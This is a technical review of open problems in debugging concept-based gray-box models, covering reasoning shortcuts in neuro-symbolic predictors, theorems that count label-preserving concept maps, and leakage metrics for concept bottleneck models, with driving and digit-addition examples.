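# Open problems in debugging gray-box models whose concepts can be wrong when the prediction is right

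## What gray-box models are and how a wrong concept can yield a right prediction

A gray-box model is a machine-learning model with an inspectable layer of concepts between the raw input and the prediction. A neural network, the concept extractor, turns an input such as a photograph into values for a limited set of properties ("wheel", "leaf", "red light"). A second part, the aggregator, computes the prediction from those values. These models are called gray-box because they fall between black-box models, whose internal quantities have no agreed meaning, and models simple enough to read in full. Researchers have proposed them for uses such as medical imaging and driving, where someone may need to know why a system made a decision and to repair the system if the reason was bad.

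That repair work, usually called debugging, is harder when the prediction is right but the concepts behind it are wrong, because a developer who checks only predictions will miss the error.

### The two stages and the explanation they provide

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models*, give the general form. For an input x, the extractor produces k numbers c_1(x), …, c_k(x), called concept activations. In the simplest aggregator, each class y has one weight w_j per concept, and the score of the class is

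s_y(x) = Σ_j w_j c_j(x).

The softmax function then converts the scores of all classes into probabilities. Suppose a model tells cars from plants. If "wheel" has activation 0.9 and "leaf" 0.1, and their weights for the class "car" are 2 and −1, the score for "car" is 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7. Some designs, such as self-explaining neural networks, compute new weights for each input, but the score is still a weighted sum.

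The model's explanation of a prediction is the list of pairs (w_j, c_j(x)). Nothing else enters the score, so the list faithfully describes how the aggregator computed it. Explanations reconstructed afterwards for a black-box model are not guaranteed to be faithful.

The guarantee stops at the concept layer, however. A neural network produces each activation, and Bontempelli and colleagues call the concepts themselves "completely black-box". The list shows that "wheel" contributed 1.8 to the score, but not which pixels produced the 0.9 or whether there was a wheel in the picture. To find that out, a developer needs the after-the-fact attribution methods that gray-box models were supposed to make unnecessary. Bontempelli and colleagues suggest replacing a troublesome concept with a small gray-box model built from simpler concepts, such as shape and colour. This helps where such concepts exist,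 but they too have to be extracted from the input, and making the extractor itself inspectable remains an open problem.

### Three families, three origins of concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts and label them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) resized one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and added a training loss that pulls each unit towards the human annotation. The concepts were ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, for knee x-rays, and 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour, for bird photographs. The paper compared three training schemes. An independent bottleneck trains the aggregator on the true concept labels, while a sequential one trains it on the finished extractor's outputs. A joint bottleneck trains both parts together on a weighted sum of concept error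 and task error, so reducing task error can also change the concepts. Because annotating so many concepts is expensive, "post-hoc" variants keep a pretrained network fixed and learn only a small projection from its activations to concepts. The concept labels then come from a separate annotated image collection or from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that even random projections, which represent no concepts, can reach competitive task accuracy, so accuracy reveals little about whether a projection has captured the intended concepts.

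Part-prototype networks learn concepts that have no names. In ProtoPNet, the original image classifier of this type, the concepts are prototypes, which are vectors in the network's internal space that correspond to parts of training images. Each class has a fixed number of prototypes, and training pushes each one to respond to images of its own class and not to others. A prototype's activation measures how strongly some patch of a new image matches it. The user sees the training patches that activate a prototype most and has to work out what they have in common, which is not always possible. Bontempelli and colleagues give the example of a prototype that responds to a yellow square. It may be responding to the shape, the colour or both, and the patch alone does not show which.

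Neuro-symbolic predictors take the names of their concepts from logical rules that a designer usually supplies in advance. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field, describe the usual training set-up: the data contain inputs and task labels but no concept labels, so the training process has to fill in the concept values by itself. In the probabilistic version, the probability of a label y is the total probability of all concept combinations c that the rules allow together with it:

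p(y | x) = (1/Z) Σ_c 1[(c, y) satisfies the rules] · p(c | x).

The bracketed term is 1 when the rules hold and 0 otherwise, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the rule is to stop exactly when there is a red light or a pedestrian, and the extractor independently gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2. Both are absent with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the model stops with probability 0.92. Training adjusts the extractor until the correct labels become likely, so the extractor can learn any concept values that produce those labels.

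### A car that stops for the wrong reason

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives what has become the standard example of this looseness. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the extractor's "red light" unit fires for either one, while its "pedestrian" unit never fires. The "red light" unit is then on exactly when the car must stop, so every label is correct. But the explanation is false whenever a pedestrian crosses at a green light, because it gives a red light as the reason for stopping.

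More data of the same kind would not expose the error. Even if the training set contained every combination of lights and pedestrians, the faulty extractor would still yield the same label as the correct one for every example.

Now an engineer reuses the extractor in an ambulance, under a new rule: in an emergency, ignore red lights and stop only for pedestrians.

| Scene | "Red light" unit | "Pedestrian" unit | Car's action (ordinary rule) | Correct action for ambulance | Ambulance's action |
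|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | off | off | go, correct | go | go |
| Red light only | on | off | stop, correct | go | go |
| Pedestrian only | on | off | stop, correct | stop | **go** |
| Pedestrian and red light | on | off | stop, correct | stop | **go** |

The ambulance drives at the pedestrian because its "pedestrian" unit is silent. If that unit had worked, the ambulance would have stopped despite the overactive "red light" unit, and the only damage would have been a misleading explanation. Under the ordinary rule, the car behaves the same whether or not the "pedestrian" unit works, so nobody could tell from its driving record which version the ambulance would receive.

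Marconato, Vergari and colleagues measured how far concepts can be wrong when predictions are right on BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam scenes with 21 concepts and four possible driving actions. They trained DeepProbLog, a probabilistic neuro-symbolic predictor, on action labels alone. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, here out of 100) was 71.4 on the actions but 39.4 on the concepts. The concepts in this dataset are hard to recognise, but that explains only part of the gap, since an extractor trained directly on concept labels scored 60.3. For some actions, DeepProbLog predicted the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was.

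Those figures date from 2023. The 2026 overview lists several later benchmarks with the same failure and still describes it as hard to detect or prevent without concept labels. Its frequency outside benchmarks is unknown, largely because an auditor needs the true concept values to recognise the error, and systems in use rarely come with them. The problem can also occur without explicit rules. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) points out that a single filter in an ordinary image network could learn to detect both red lights and pedestrians without separating them.

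### Four different faults

The driving case is an example of wrong grounding, in which the concept responds to something other than what its name refers to. Researchers call wrong grounding a reasoning shortcut when the aggregator's rules still produce the right task labels. The number of these shortcuts depends on the rules and the data, and one can count them under simplifying assumptions.

Leakage is a subtler problem, in which a concept's value carries information that its name does not cover. Imagine a "red light" unit that fires only for red lights, but at 0.95 when a pedestrian is also present and at 0.80 otherwise. Rounded to yes or no, the concept is perfect, yet a learned aggregator can still detect pedestrians from the decimals and use them in its prediction. The effect may be large. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues,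 2026) reports that classifiers trained only on the human annotations of individual bird photographs identified the species at best 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used concept models have reported accuracies above 70% on the same birds. This gap shows that the listed concepts alone are unlikely to account for the accuracy, but it does not measure leakage, because the annotations are noisy, with a single worker per image, and some of the surplus may be legitimate visual detail that a yes-or-no label misses. It is also unsettled whether leakage does harm in a given model. When the list of concepts is incomplete, a model may need extra information to do its task at all, and judging whether the leakage is harmful requires tracing where that information came from.

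A concept can also have the right value but rest on the wrong evidence. The car's "red light" unit might respond to the brake lights of the vehicles ahead, which usually come on at the same time. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) gave an early sign of this problem. Its maps of the pixels that influenced a "wing" concept covered the entire bird, though the paper cautions that such maps may not suit this purpose. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) distinguish this fault from leakage, which concerns the information a concept value contains. They altered parts of the input irrelevant to a concept and found that its value often changed, even in datasets that offer no shortcut to learn.

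Saralajew and colleagues have since identified one cause. They built a diagnostic bird model in which each concept score depends on a single small image patch, so they could trace its source exactly. The usual training labels for this dataset give every image of a species the same attributes. With those labels, the highest activation was near the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the model was detecting wings, bodies and tails from the head. The head is a good guide to the species, and under these labels the species determines every attribute. Labeling each image separately raised the figure for body concepts to 46%, but tail and leg concepts stayed below 10%.

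Wrong weights are a fault of the aggregator. Even if all the concepts are sound, the aggregator may rely on one that merely correlates with the label in the training data. Bontempelli and colleagues give the example of watermarks that happen to appear on the images of one class. In the car example, a correctly detected "crosswalk" would get a large weight for stopping because most of the recorded stops took place at crosswalks. This fault is the easiest to see because the explanation shows the weight. A neuro-symbolic predictor with fixed rules cannot learn this fault, although its designer can write a bad rule. When a model learns its weights and concepts together, errors in the two can cancel out. For example, an inverted concept with a weight of the opposite sign gives the same ranking of classes as the correct pair, which is a simple case of a joint reasoning shortcut.

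### What wrong concepts cost, and when they cost nothing

The first harm is to whoever reads the explanation. When the weights are wrong, the explanation is still an accurate account of a bad decision. The other faults make it false or incomplete, and a person who acts on it will look for the problem in the wrong place. Well-calibrated predictions don't prevent this. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that a model's confidence in its labels can be accurate while the concepts behind them are spurious.

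The predictions can also fail on new data. Suppose a model learns to add handwritten digits from two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues use this case to show that a wrong reading of the digits can fit both examples. The model could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Given a 3 and a 4, it would then answer 4 instead of 7. A "red light" unit that depends on brake lights would fail in the same way on an empty road at night. High concept accuracy on held-out data doesn't rule out this failure if those data share the coincidence, a caveat that Koh and colleagues already attached to their own measurements.

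The ambulance failed when it reused faulty concepts. This risk is particularly important because developers build gray-box models partly in the hope of reusing their concepts. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) describes the typical case, in which every rule holds during training and the error appears only in later tasks that use the same concepts. Further training can spread the error. If developers also teach the faulty car to stop at stop signs, the extractor may label them "red light".

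Wrong concepts also undermine formal verification, though less obviously. Engineers use formal verification to prove that a network has some property. In the neuro-symbolic version, they state the property in terms of concepts, such as "the vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian", and rely on a trained extractor to define "pedestrian". With the faulty extractor from the table, the pedestrian unit never fires, so the condition never holds and the property is vacuously true for every input. The ambulance would therefore pass verification whether or not it stops for real pedestrians.

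Shortcuts do not matter to someone who needs only correct labels, if the rule is unchanged from training and the data resemble the training data. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues state that shortcuts do not reduce label accuracy in that setting. In models that enforce the rules at prediction time, shortcuts also do not weaken the guarantee that predictions obey the rules, because the guarantee holds whatever the concepts refer to. A program that sorts dashcam frames into "stop" and "go" for a traffic survey can keep using the faulty extractor if the survey needs only the labels.

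## Why correct labels do not determine the concepts

The stopping rule in the car example gives the same label for several combinations of concepts, so a correct label does not show which combination the image contained. Most tasks have this ambiguity because they have far more possible combinations of concepts than labels. In the BDD-OIA driving data, 21 yes-or-no concepts allow about two million combinations, while the four yes-or-no actions allow at most 16.

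Since 2023, theorists have worked out how to count the wrong groundings a task permits and when it permits none. Most of their results cover neuro-symbolic predictors, whose rules are fixed in advance, but a model that learns its aggregator can fail in additional ways.

### A map from true concepts to learned ones

Write g for the true concept values in an image and c for the values the extractor produces. If "red light" comes first and "pedestrian" second, a pedestrian crossing at a green light is g = (0, 1). The faulty car from the previous section outputs c = (1, 0) for this image. Its outputs for all four true combinations form a map, α:

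α(0,0) = (0,0), α(1,0) = (1,0), α(0,1) = (1,0), α(1,1) = (1,0).

A correct extractor has the identity map, α(g) = g. Let β(c) be the label that the rule assigns to the concept vector c. A reasoning shortcut is any α other than the identity for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

The faulty car meets this condition because the rule gives "stop" for every vector except (0,0), and α never turns (0,0) into another vector or another vector into (0,0).

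In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues define α(g) as the extractor's average output over all images whose true concepts are g. This reduces a neural network to a small table that one can analyse exactly, but the averaging loses detail. Suppose α sends "pedestrian only" to the correct vector half the time and to "red light only" the other half. α would be the same whether the extractor is undecided about every such image or is right on daytime images and confidently wrong on night-time ones. If α sends each g to a single vector with certainty, the shortcut is deterministic. The counting below covers only deterministic shortcuts.

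The analysis assumes three things about the task. The true concepts, which the model's list must match, include everything in the image that is relevant to the label. Each image determines the values of its concepts, and each combination of concept values has exactly one correct label. Adding clearly written digits meets all three assumptions. A dashcam frame so foggy that nobody could tell whether someone is crossing violates the second.

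### Counting the shortcuts

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues gave a formula for the number of deterministic maps that preserve every label. Their sum includes the identity, so the number of shortcuts is one less:

number of shortcuts = Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for all g in supp(G)] − 1.

The sum runs over every map α that the extractor can represent, so restricting the network can reduce the number of terms. The bracket equals 1 if α preserves the label of every combination in supp(G), the set of true concept combinations that occur in the training data, and 0 otherwise. The rule affects the bracket through β. The bracket's only condition is that the labels are correct, and an additional training objective would add further conditions. Most remedies change the extractor, the training data, the rule or the training objective.

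When the training data contain every combination and the extractor can represent any map, the sum has a simple closed form. If M concept vectors share a label, the extractor can map each one to any of the M without changing the label, which gives M^M possibilities for that label. The number of label-preserving maps is the product of these numbers over all labels.

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are equal. The vectors (0,0) and (1,1) therefore have label 0, while (0,1) and (1,0) have label 1. A label-preserving map can send each vector to either of the two vectors with the same label, so there are 2² · 2² = 16 such maps. One is the identity and the other 15 are shortcuts. One shortcut sends both (0,0) and (1,1) to (0,0), and both (0,1) and (1,0) to (0,1). The first learned bit is then always 0, and the second always equals the label.

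If the network processes each bit separately, a learned bit can depend only on its own true bit. The network can keep the bit, flip it, or always output 0 or 1. A constant output fails because the predicted label would no longer depend on that bit. Flipping only one of the bits inverts every label. This leaves two maps, the identity and the one that flips both bits. The restriction therefore reduces the number of shortcuts from 15 to 1, but the remaining shortcut gets every concept wrong in every example.

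The driving rule is less symmetrical. If we add a "green light" concept to the other two, the car can go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Of the eight concept vectors, one means "go" and seven mean "stop". A map that preserves the labels must send the "go" vector to itself, but it can send each "stop" vector to any of the seven. There are 1¹ · 7⁷ = 823,543 such maps, and all except the identity, 823,542 in total, are shortcuts. This count is calculated from the formula, not measured on trained models, and it assumes that nothing restricts the extractor.

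The same calculation for other tasks shows how quickly the numbers grow:

| Rule, with every combination in the training data | Concept vectors per label | Shortcuts, extractor unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for a red light or a pedestrian (two concepts) | 1 and 3 | 26 |
| XOR of two bits | 2 and 2 | 15 |
| XOR of three bits | 4 and 4 | 65,535 |
| Go only on green with no red light or pedestrian | 1 and 7 | 823,542 |
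| Sum of two digits from 0 to 9 | between 1 and 10 | about 5 × 10⁷⁸ |

Marconato and colleagues obtained 7⁷ · 280²⁸⁰ maps, a number with 692 digits, for the rules on moving forward and stopping in BDD-OIA. Enumerating the maps is therefore infeasible for most real tasks. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) proved in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* that counting shortcuts is #P-complete, so no efficient general method for counting them is known or expected.

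Some shortcuts do more damage than others. An ambulance that reuses the extractor under a different rule depends on the "pedestrian" unit. To keep that unit correct, a map must send each of the four "stop" vectors with a pedestrian to one of those four, and each of the three without a pedestrian to one of those three. That leaves 4⁴ · 3³ = 6,912 of the 823,543 maps, or fewer than one in a hundred. This fraction gives every map equal weight, but a neural network may learn some maps much more easily than others, so the fraction is not the probability that training will produce a safe extractor.

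Trained models do learn these shortcuts when nothing restricts them. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic predictor on the XOR of three bits. They used DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss (which penalises a network during training for outputs that break the rule) and Logic Tensor Networks (which replace true and false with degrees of truth). They gave the networks the true bits as input and included all eight combinations. They kept training until they had 30 nearly optimal models of each kind, and every one had learned a shortcut. Errors in perception cannot be the cause, because the input already contained the correct concepts and the networks only had to copy them. On sums of two handwritten digits, again with every combination in the data, the share of models with a shortcut was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor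 Networks. When the researchers made the networks process each bit or digit separately, the share fell to zero on both tasks.

The three methods handle uncertain concepts differently, but once the concepts are certain, they all follow the same rule and give the same label. This is why they share the same deterministic shortcuts, and switching from one method to another does not remove any.

Processing the digits separately worked because each had its own image. Doing the same for the concepts in the driving rule would eliminate shortcuts, since a "red light" unit that cannot respond to pedestrians has to respond to red lights. But a dashcam frame shows the light and the pedestrian together, so someone would first have to identify which pixels belong to each.

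### What more data can and cannot change

More examples of the same combinations would not expose the faulty car's error, because the counting formula depends on the data only through the set supp(G), which those examples leave unchanged.

Each new combination of digits adds a condition that the network's readings must satisfy, and a few well-chosen combinations can be enough to determine the concepts. Given the two sums from the previous section, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network that processes each digit separately can read 4 and 5 in ten ways that add up to 9, and 3 and 2 in six ways that add up to 5. Only one of the 60 combined readings is correct. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 means that 5 must have the value 5 and 4 the value 4, so only the six readings of 3 and 2 remain. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then determines 3 and 2. Marconato and colleagues use these two extra sums to show that a small change to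 the data can remove every shortcut.

The 2023 experiments included a harder version of the same problem, with 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs in the training data. In every pair, both digits were even or both were odd. The reading below swaps the two groups completely and still gets every training sum right:

- 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 become 5, 7, 9, 1, 3
- 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 become 6, 8, 0, 2, 4

For example, a model that reads 4 + 8 as 9 + 3 still gets the correct sum, 12. All models processed the digits separately, yet their F1 scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 out of 100 on the digits and from 85.1 to 99.3 on the sums. The training set contained 6,720 examples, but ten times as many examples of the same pairs would have permitted the same swap.

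Even with complete data, 15 shortcuts remain for XOR and 823,542 for driving. Reducing these numbers further requires changing one of the other factors.

Missing combinations have a second effect, because by definition a map counts as a shortcut even if it differs from the identity only on combinations that never occur in training. Suppose no training image shows a red and a green light together. This removes two of the eight vectors from the data, so the rule no longer constrains where a map sends them. The formula then gives 7⁵ · 8² − 1 = 1,075,647 shortcuts, of which 63 are wrong only on the missing combinations. Those 63 matter only if the car will meet such a scene, for example at a junction where it can see two sets of lights. He and Li (2025) count only errors on combinations that occur in the data, so results from the two approaches are not directly comparable.

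### When no shortcuts in the count means correct concepts

Even if the count is zero, a model might have wrong concepts, because the formula does not count maps that spread their probability over several concept vectors. In the XOR task, an extractor could give (0,0) and (1,1) a probability of one half each for every image with label 0. Both vectors lead to label 0, so the prediction is correct with certainty even though the extractor does not distinguish between them. For probabilistic predictors, any blend of label-preserving maps also preserves the labels, so a single deterministic shortcut implies infinitely many blended ones.

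Some extractors cannot express these blends. Many predictors treat the concepts as independent given the image to keep the computation manageable. If such a model gives each bit a probability of one half, it assigns equal probability to all four vectors, including the two with the wrong label, so it predicts the correct label with a probability of only one half. Training on labels then pushes the model towards confidence in a single vector, which may be the wrong one.

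What remains is the possibility of blended shortcuts in a task with no deterministic ones. A condition called extremality rules this out. It comes from Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. Take two concept vectors c and c′ that lead to different labels, and blend them with weights λ and 1 − λ, both greater than zero. An aggregator is extremal if the blend always makes it less certain of its best label than it was for the more certain of the two:

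max_y β(λc + (1 − λ)c′)_y < max( max_y β(c)_y , max_y β(c′)_y ).

In digit addition, (0,1) gives the sum 1 and (0,2) gives the sum 2. A probabilistic aggregator that receives an even blend of the two assigns a probability of one half to each sum. This lowers the likelihood of the correct sum, so an optimal model will not blend them. An aggregator that first rounds to the most probable concept vector would fail the condition. Given a blend of 60% (0,1) and 40% (0,2), it would return the sum 1 with full certainty, and the label loss would not correct the 40% that the extractor wrongly assigned to (0,2).

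The resulting theorem, as Marconato and colleagues restate it, requires the three assumptions about the task and an extremal aggregator that follows the correct rule. If these conditions hold and the count of deterministic shortcuts is zero, every model that reaches the maximum likelihood on unlimited data has the correct concepts on that data. Probabilistic predictors such as DeepProbLog satisfy extremality, as does the Semantic Loss. For Logic Tensor Networks, it depends on the choice of fuzzy operators. The theorem is valuable because it reduces a question about all possible networks to one about a finite number of maps, but developers still face the hard part, which is getting the count to zero.

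Takemura and colleagues show that a task can have shortcuts even if swapping any two concept values breaks its rule. They study one-to-one mappings, in which no two concepts collapse into one, and prove that if a task has no shortcuts, every such swap breaks the rule. The converse fails because shortcuts can also move three or more values in a cycle. Suppose a rule fixes only the differences between three symbols, counted around a circle of three values, so that the second is one step after the first and the third is one step after the second. The correct reading (0,1,2) and the rotated readings (1,2,0) and (2,0,1) all satisfy the rule, but swapping any two values breaks it.

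### How far concept error can exceed label error

The results so far concern models that get every label right. Other work allows for wrong labels. It uses statistical learning theory to relate a model's expected error on labels, called the label risk, to its expected error on concepts, called the concept risk. If a small label risk guaranteed a small concept risk, checking predictions would be a sound way to check concepts.

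Yang and colleagues (2024) proved that no such guarantee holds in general. As Marconato and colleagues present the result, both risks use the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The theorem depends on the knowledge complexity, which is the number of concept vectors that the rule excludes for a label, averaged over the labels as they occur in the data. In the driving task with three concepts, "go" excludes seven of the eight vectors and "stop" excludes one. If a quarter of the images show "go", the knowledge complexity is 0.25 · 7 + 0.75 · 1 = 2.5. Its maximum is the number of concept vectors minus one, here 7, which the task would reach only if every image showed "go".

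Whenever the complexity is below that maximum, there is an extractor with zero label risk and unbounded concept risk. The proof assumes that the true concepts determine the labels and that the extractor can represent any function. Unbounded concept risk does not require many errors. Under the log loss, a model has infinite risk if it gives zero probability to the correct concept vector in even one scene out of a thousand. The faulty car does this whenever a pedestrian crosses at a green light, but its share of wrong concepts may be small. The theorem proves only that such an extractor exists, not how often training finds one.

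He and Li (2025) describe the size of the problem more precisely by collecting all the readings of the concepts that satisfy the rule on the observed data. Labels are enough to learn the concepts if and only if there is just one such reading. If there are several, the concept error that remains with unlimited data depends on how much the readings disagree. In the driving task, all 823,543 label-preserving maps agree on the "go" scene, which must map to itself, so only the scenes in which the car stops are uncertain. For XOR with separate processing, the two remaining readings disagree on every bit.

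Wang and colleagues (2023) found conditions under which label risk does limit concept risk. Their input consists of k separate parts, such as k images of digits, and the model applies the same classifier to each. The rule must be "k-unambiguous": if all k parts have the same value, changing that value everywhere must change the label. Addition of two digits qualifies because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all have different sums. The XOR of two bits does not, since (0,0) and (1,1) both give 0. If the rule qualifies, then as the label risk approaches zero,

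concept risk ≤ constant · (label risk)^(1/k),

where both risks are now error rates between 0 and 1. If the rule does not qualify, the label risk can be 0 while the concept risk is 1, as in the shortcut that flips both bits.

A rough argument explains the exponent. Misreading a single part may leave the label unchanged, but misreading k copies of the same value in the same way must change it. If the classifier misreads a share p of the images with that value, and the k images are independent, it misreads all k in the same way in about p^k of the cases where they all have that value. A label error of 1% can therefore occur with a concept error of around 10% when k = 2 and 32% when k = 4, ignoring the constant. The number of training examples needed for a concept error below ε grows roughly as 1/ε^k, so halving the error requires about four times as much data for two digits and sixteen times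 as much for four.

The XOR of three bits is unambiguous, because (0,0,0) gives 0 and (1,1,1) gives 1, so it has no shortcuts when all three bits share one classifier. This fits the fall to zero in the 2023 experiments. If each bit had its own classifier, there would be three shortcuts, because flipping any two of the bits would leave every label correct.

The training data matter too, even when the rule qualifies. In the even-and-odd experiment, the digit pairs obeyed ordinary addition and every model processed the digits separately, yet the models still got the digits wrong. No training pair contained the same digit twice, so the data lacked the comparisons that unambiguity relies on. A developer who wants to use the theorem therefore has to check both the rule and whether repeated values occur in training. The proof also assumes that some classifier in the chosen family gets every label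 right and that the family has a finite Natarajan dimension, a standard measure of how many different labelings a set of classifiers can produce.

### When the model also learns the aggregator

In a concept bottleneck model or a part-prototype network, the aggregator β is learned rather than fixed. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues expected reasoning shortcuts to affect such models too if concept labels were scarce. Bortolotti and colleagues then extended the theory to these models by studying the pair (α, β). A joint reasoning shortcut is a wrong pair that still gives the correct label for every combination in the data.

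Their digit parity example shows what the extra freedom allows. The task is to decide whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. Suppose an extractor assigns the value 3 to every even digit and 7 to every odd one. With a fixed addition rule, the model would never output "odd", because 3 + 3, 3 + 7 and 7 + 7 are all even. A learned aggregator can instead output "odd" whenever the two values differ. Every label is then correct, although the extractor has reduced ten digits to two and the aggregator no longer adds.

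Fixing the rule would not have solved the problem, because parity is a weak constraint. With ordinary addition and a shared classifier, a map preserves the labels if it keeps the parity of every digit or flips the parity of every digit. Either way, each of the ten digits can go to any of five digits, so there are 2 · 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 such maps. Learning the aggregator adds all the maps whose errors a different β can compensate for.

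The increase is easy to calculate for the XOR of two bits with an unrestricted extractor. With the fixed rule, 16 maps preserve the labels. If the aggregator can be any function from two bits to one, 168 pairs of map and aggregator preserve them, and only one is the intended pair. Seven others only swap the bits, invert one or both, or combine a swap with inversion, and their aggregators compensate for the change. Theorists usually count these as successes, because the labels cannot show which bit came first or which value was called 1, and someone who knows the true values of a few examples could restore the names. Until then, an inverted "red light" unit misleads any user who trusts its name. The remaining 160 pairs lose or scramble information, and renaming cannot repair them. In the parity example, nobody can recover the digit 4 from a unit that has the same value for 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

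Bortolotti and colleagues derived conditions under which a model must recover both the concepts and the aggregator. Takemura and colleagues summarise the result, which resembles the one for fixed rules, as showing that removing all deterministic joint shortcuts also removes all the others. In the experiments, existing methods often failed to meet the conditions, even when the researchers combined several natural remedies. Marconato and colleagues add in their 2026 overview that in practice models often collapse many concepts into a few combinations, as in the parity example. This is a particular problem for methods that learn concepts first and name them later, because those methods need the distinctions between concepts to survive training.

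### What the theory does not yet cover

The counting results describe models at the optimum, but real training stops earlier, when the model still gets some labels wrong and its probabilities are neither 0 nor 1. A model that gets 97% of labels right may be close to the correct concepts, close to a shortcut, or close to neither. The statistical bounds apply to imperfect models, but the bound that guarantees good concepts covers only extractors that apply one classifier to separate parts of the input. Marconato and colleagues list two open problems: extending that bound to wider families of extractors, and uniting the statistical and counting approaches in one theory. Such a theory would also have to explain which shortcuts training tends to produce. It could then give developers the estimate they need of how likely a dangerous shortcut is, instead of a count of 823,542 possibilities.

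A mismatch between the model's concept list and the true one is harder to analyse, because a shortcut is defined as a map α that differs from the identity, and the identity makes sense only if both lists have the same entries. Suppose the true reasons for stopping include road works, but the model has only "red light" and "pedestrian". To get the labels right, it must switch on one of these units for road works, so no correct α exists. Every theoretical analysis in the 2026 overview assumes that the true concepts determine the labels. Designers of real systems seldom know whether their list is complete, and many tasks may have no single true list. It's unclear what should replace the identity in such cases. One candidate is a map that keeps the listed concepts correct and allows errors on the labels, but training on labels alone works against such a map.

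A similar problem arises when the rule allows more than one label, as when a driver could reasonably either wait or turn. Marconato and colleagues showed that optimal models may then include blends that no combination of deterministic shortcuts can produce. Reducing the number of deterministic shortcuts to zero would not remove these blends.

The main theorem on joint shortcuts assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, and a statistical account is largely missing. Wang and colleagues (2023) obtained some results for unknown aggregators, but these also assume a shared classifier on separate inputs, whereas a concept bottleneck model for x-rays or birds has a single image and a network that sees all of it. A useful bound for that case would state how many task labels and how many concept labels are needed to limit the error in both parts of the model at once. This is difficult because the two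 errors can compensate for each other, so a small label error does not limit either of them separately.

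## Concepts that pass an accuracy test but carry the wrong information

The shortcut counts in the previous section treat a concept as correct if it has the right value in every example. But most trained extractors output a score between 0 and 1, which developers usually round before checking it. Rounding discards the exact score, and the rounded value does not show which part of the image produced it.

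A model with 100% concept accuracy can still have two faults. One is leakage, in which a concept's exact score carries information about the label or other concepts that its true value does not contain. The other is wrong evidence, in which the extractor gets the right value from the background or from a correlated object, such as the brake lights of the cars ahead.

### A perfect concept that reveals the label

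The usual measures of leakage come from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about y in bits, and a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information I(a; y) is the amount by which knowing a reduces that uncertainty. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) used these quantities to define two leakage scores, which Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write out in full. The first is concept-task leakage (CTL):

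CTL_i = max(0, (I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)) / H(y)).

Here c_i is the true value of concept i, ĉ_i is the extractor's score for it, and y is the task label. A true concept normally carries some information about the label, which is why the designer included it, so the formula subtracts I(c_i; y) and counts only the score's excess information about the label. Dividing by H(y) gives this excess as a fraction of the total uncertainty about the label. If the extractor detects a concept so poorly that its score is less informative about the label than the true value, the difference is negative and the formula returns 0.

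Suppose c and y are independent fair coins, so the concept has no bearing on the label. The extractor produces these scores:

| True concept c | Label y | Score ĉ | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The rounded score is always correct, but each of the four scores occurs with only one label, so the score determines the label. I(ĉ; y) therefore equals H(y), which is one bit, while I(c; y) is zero. This makes CTL (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value.

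Whether a model can use this information depends on its aggregator. As the score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the label alternates between 0 and 1, so a weighted sum with a single cutoff gets at most three of the four cases right. A small neural network could get all four right. A weighted sum could too if a second unit's value were exactly c, because subtracting 0.7 times that value from the score leaves 0.2 when the label is 1 and 0.1 when it is 0. CTL is 1 with all three aggregators because it measures the information in the score, not how the aggregator uses it.

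The second formula, inter-concept leakage (ICL), compares two predicted concepts with each other:

ICL_ij = max(0, (I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) − I(c_i; c_j)) / √(H(ĉ_i) H(ĉ_j))).

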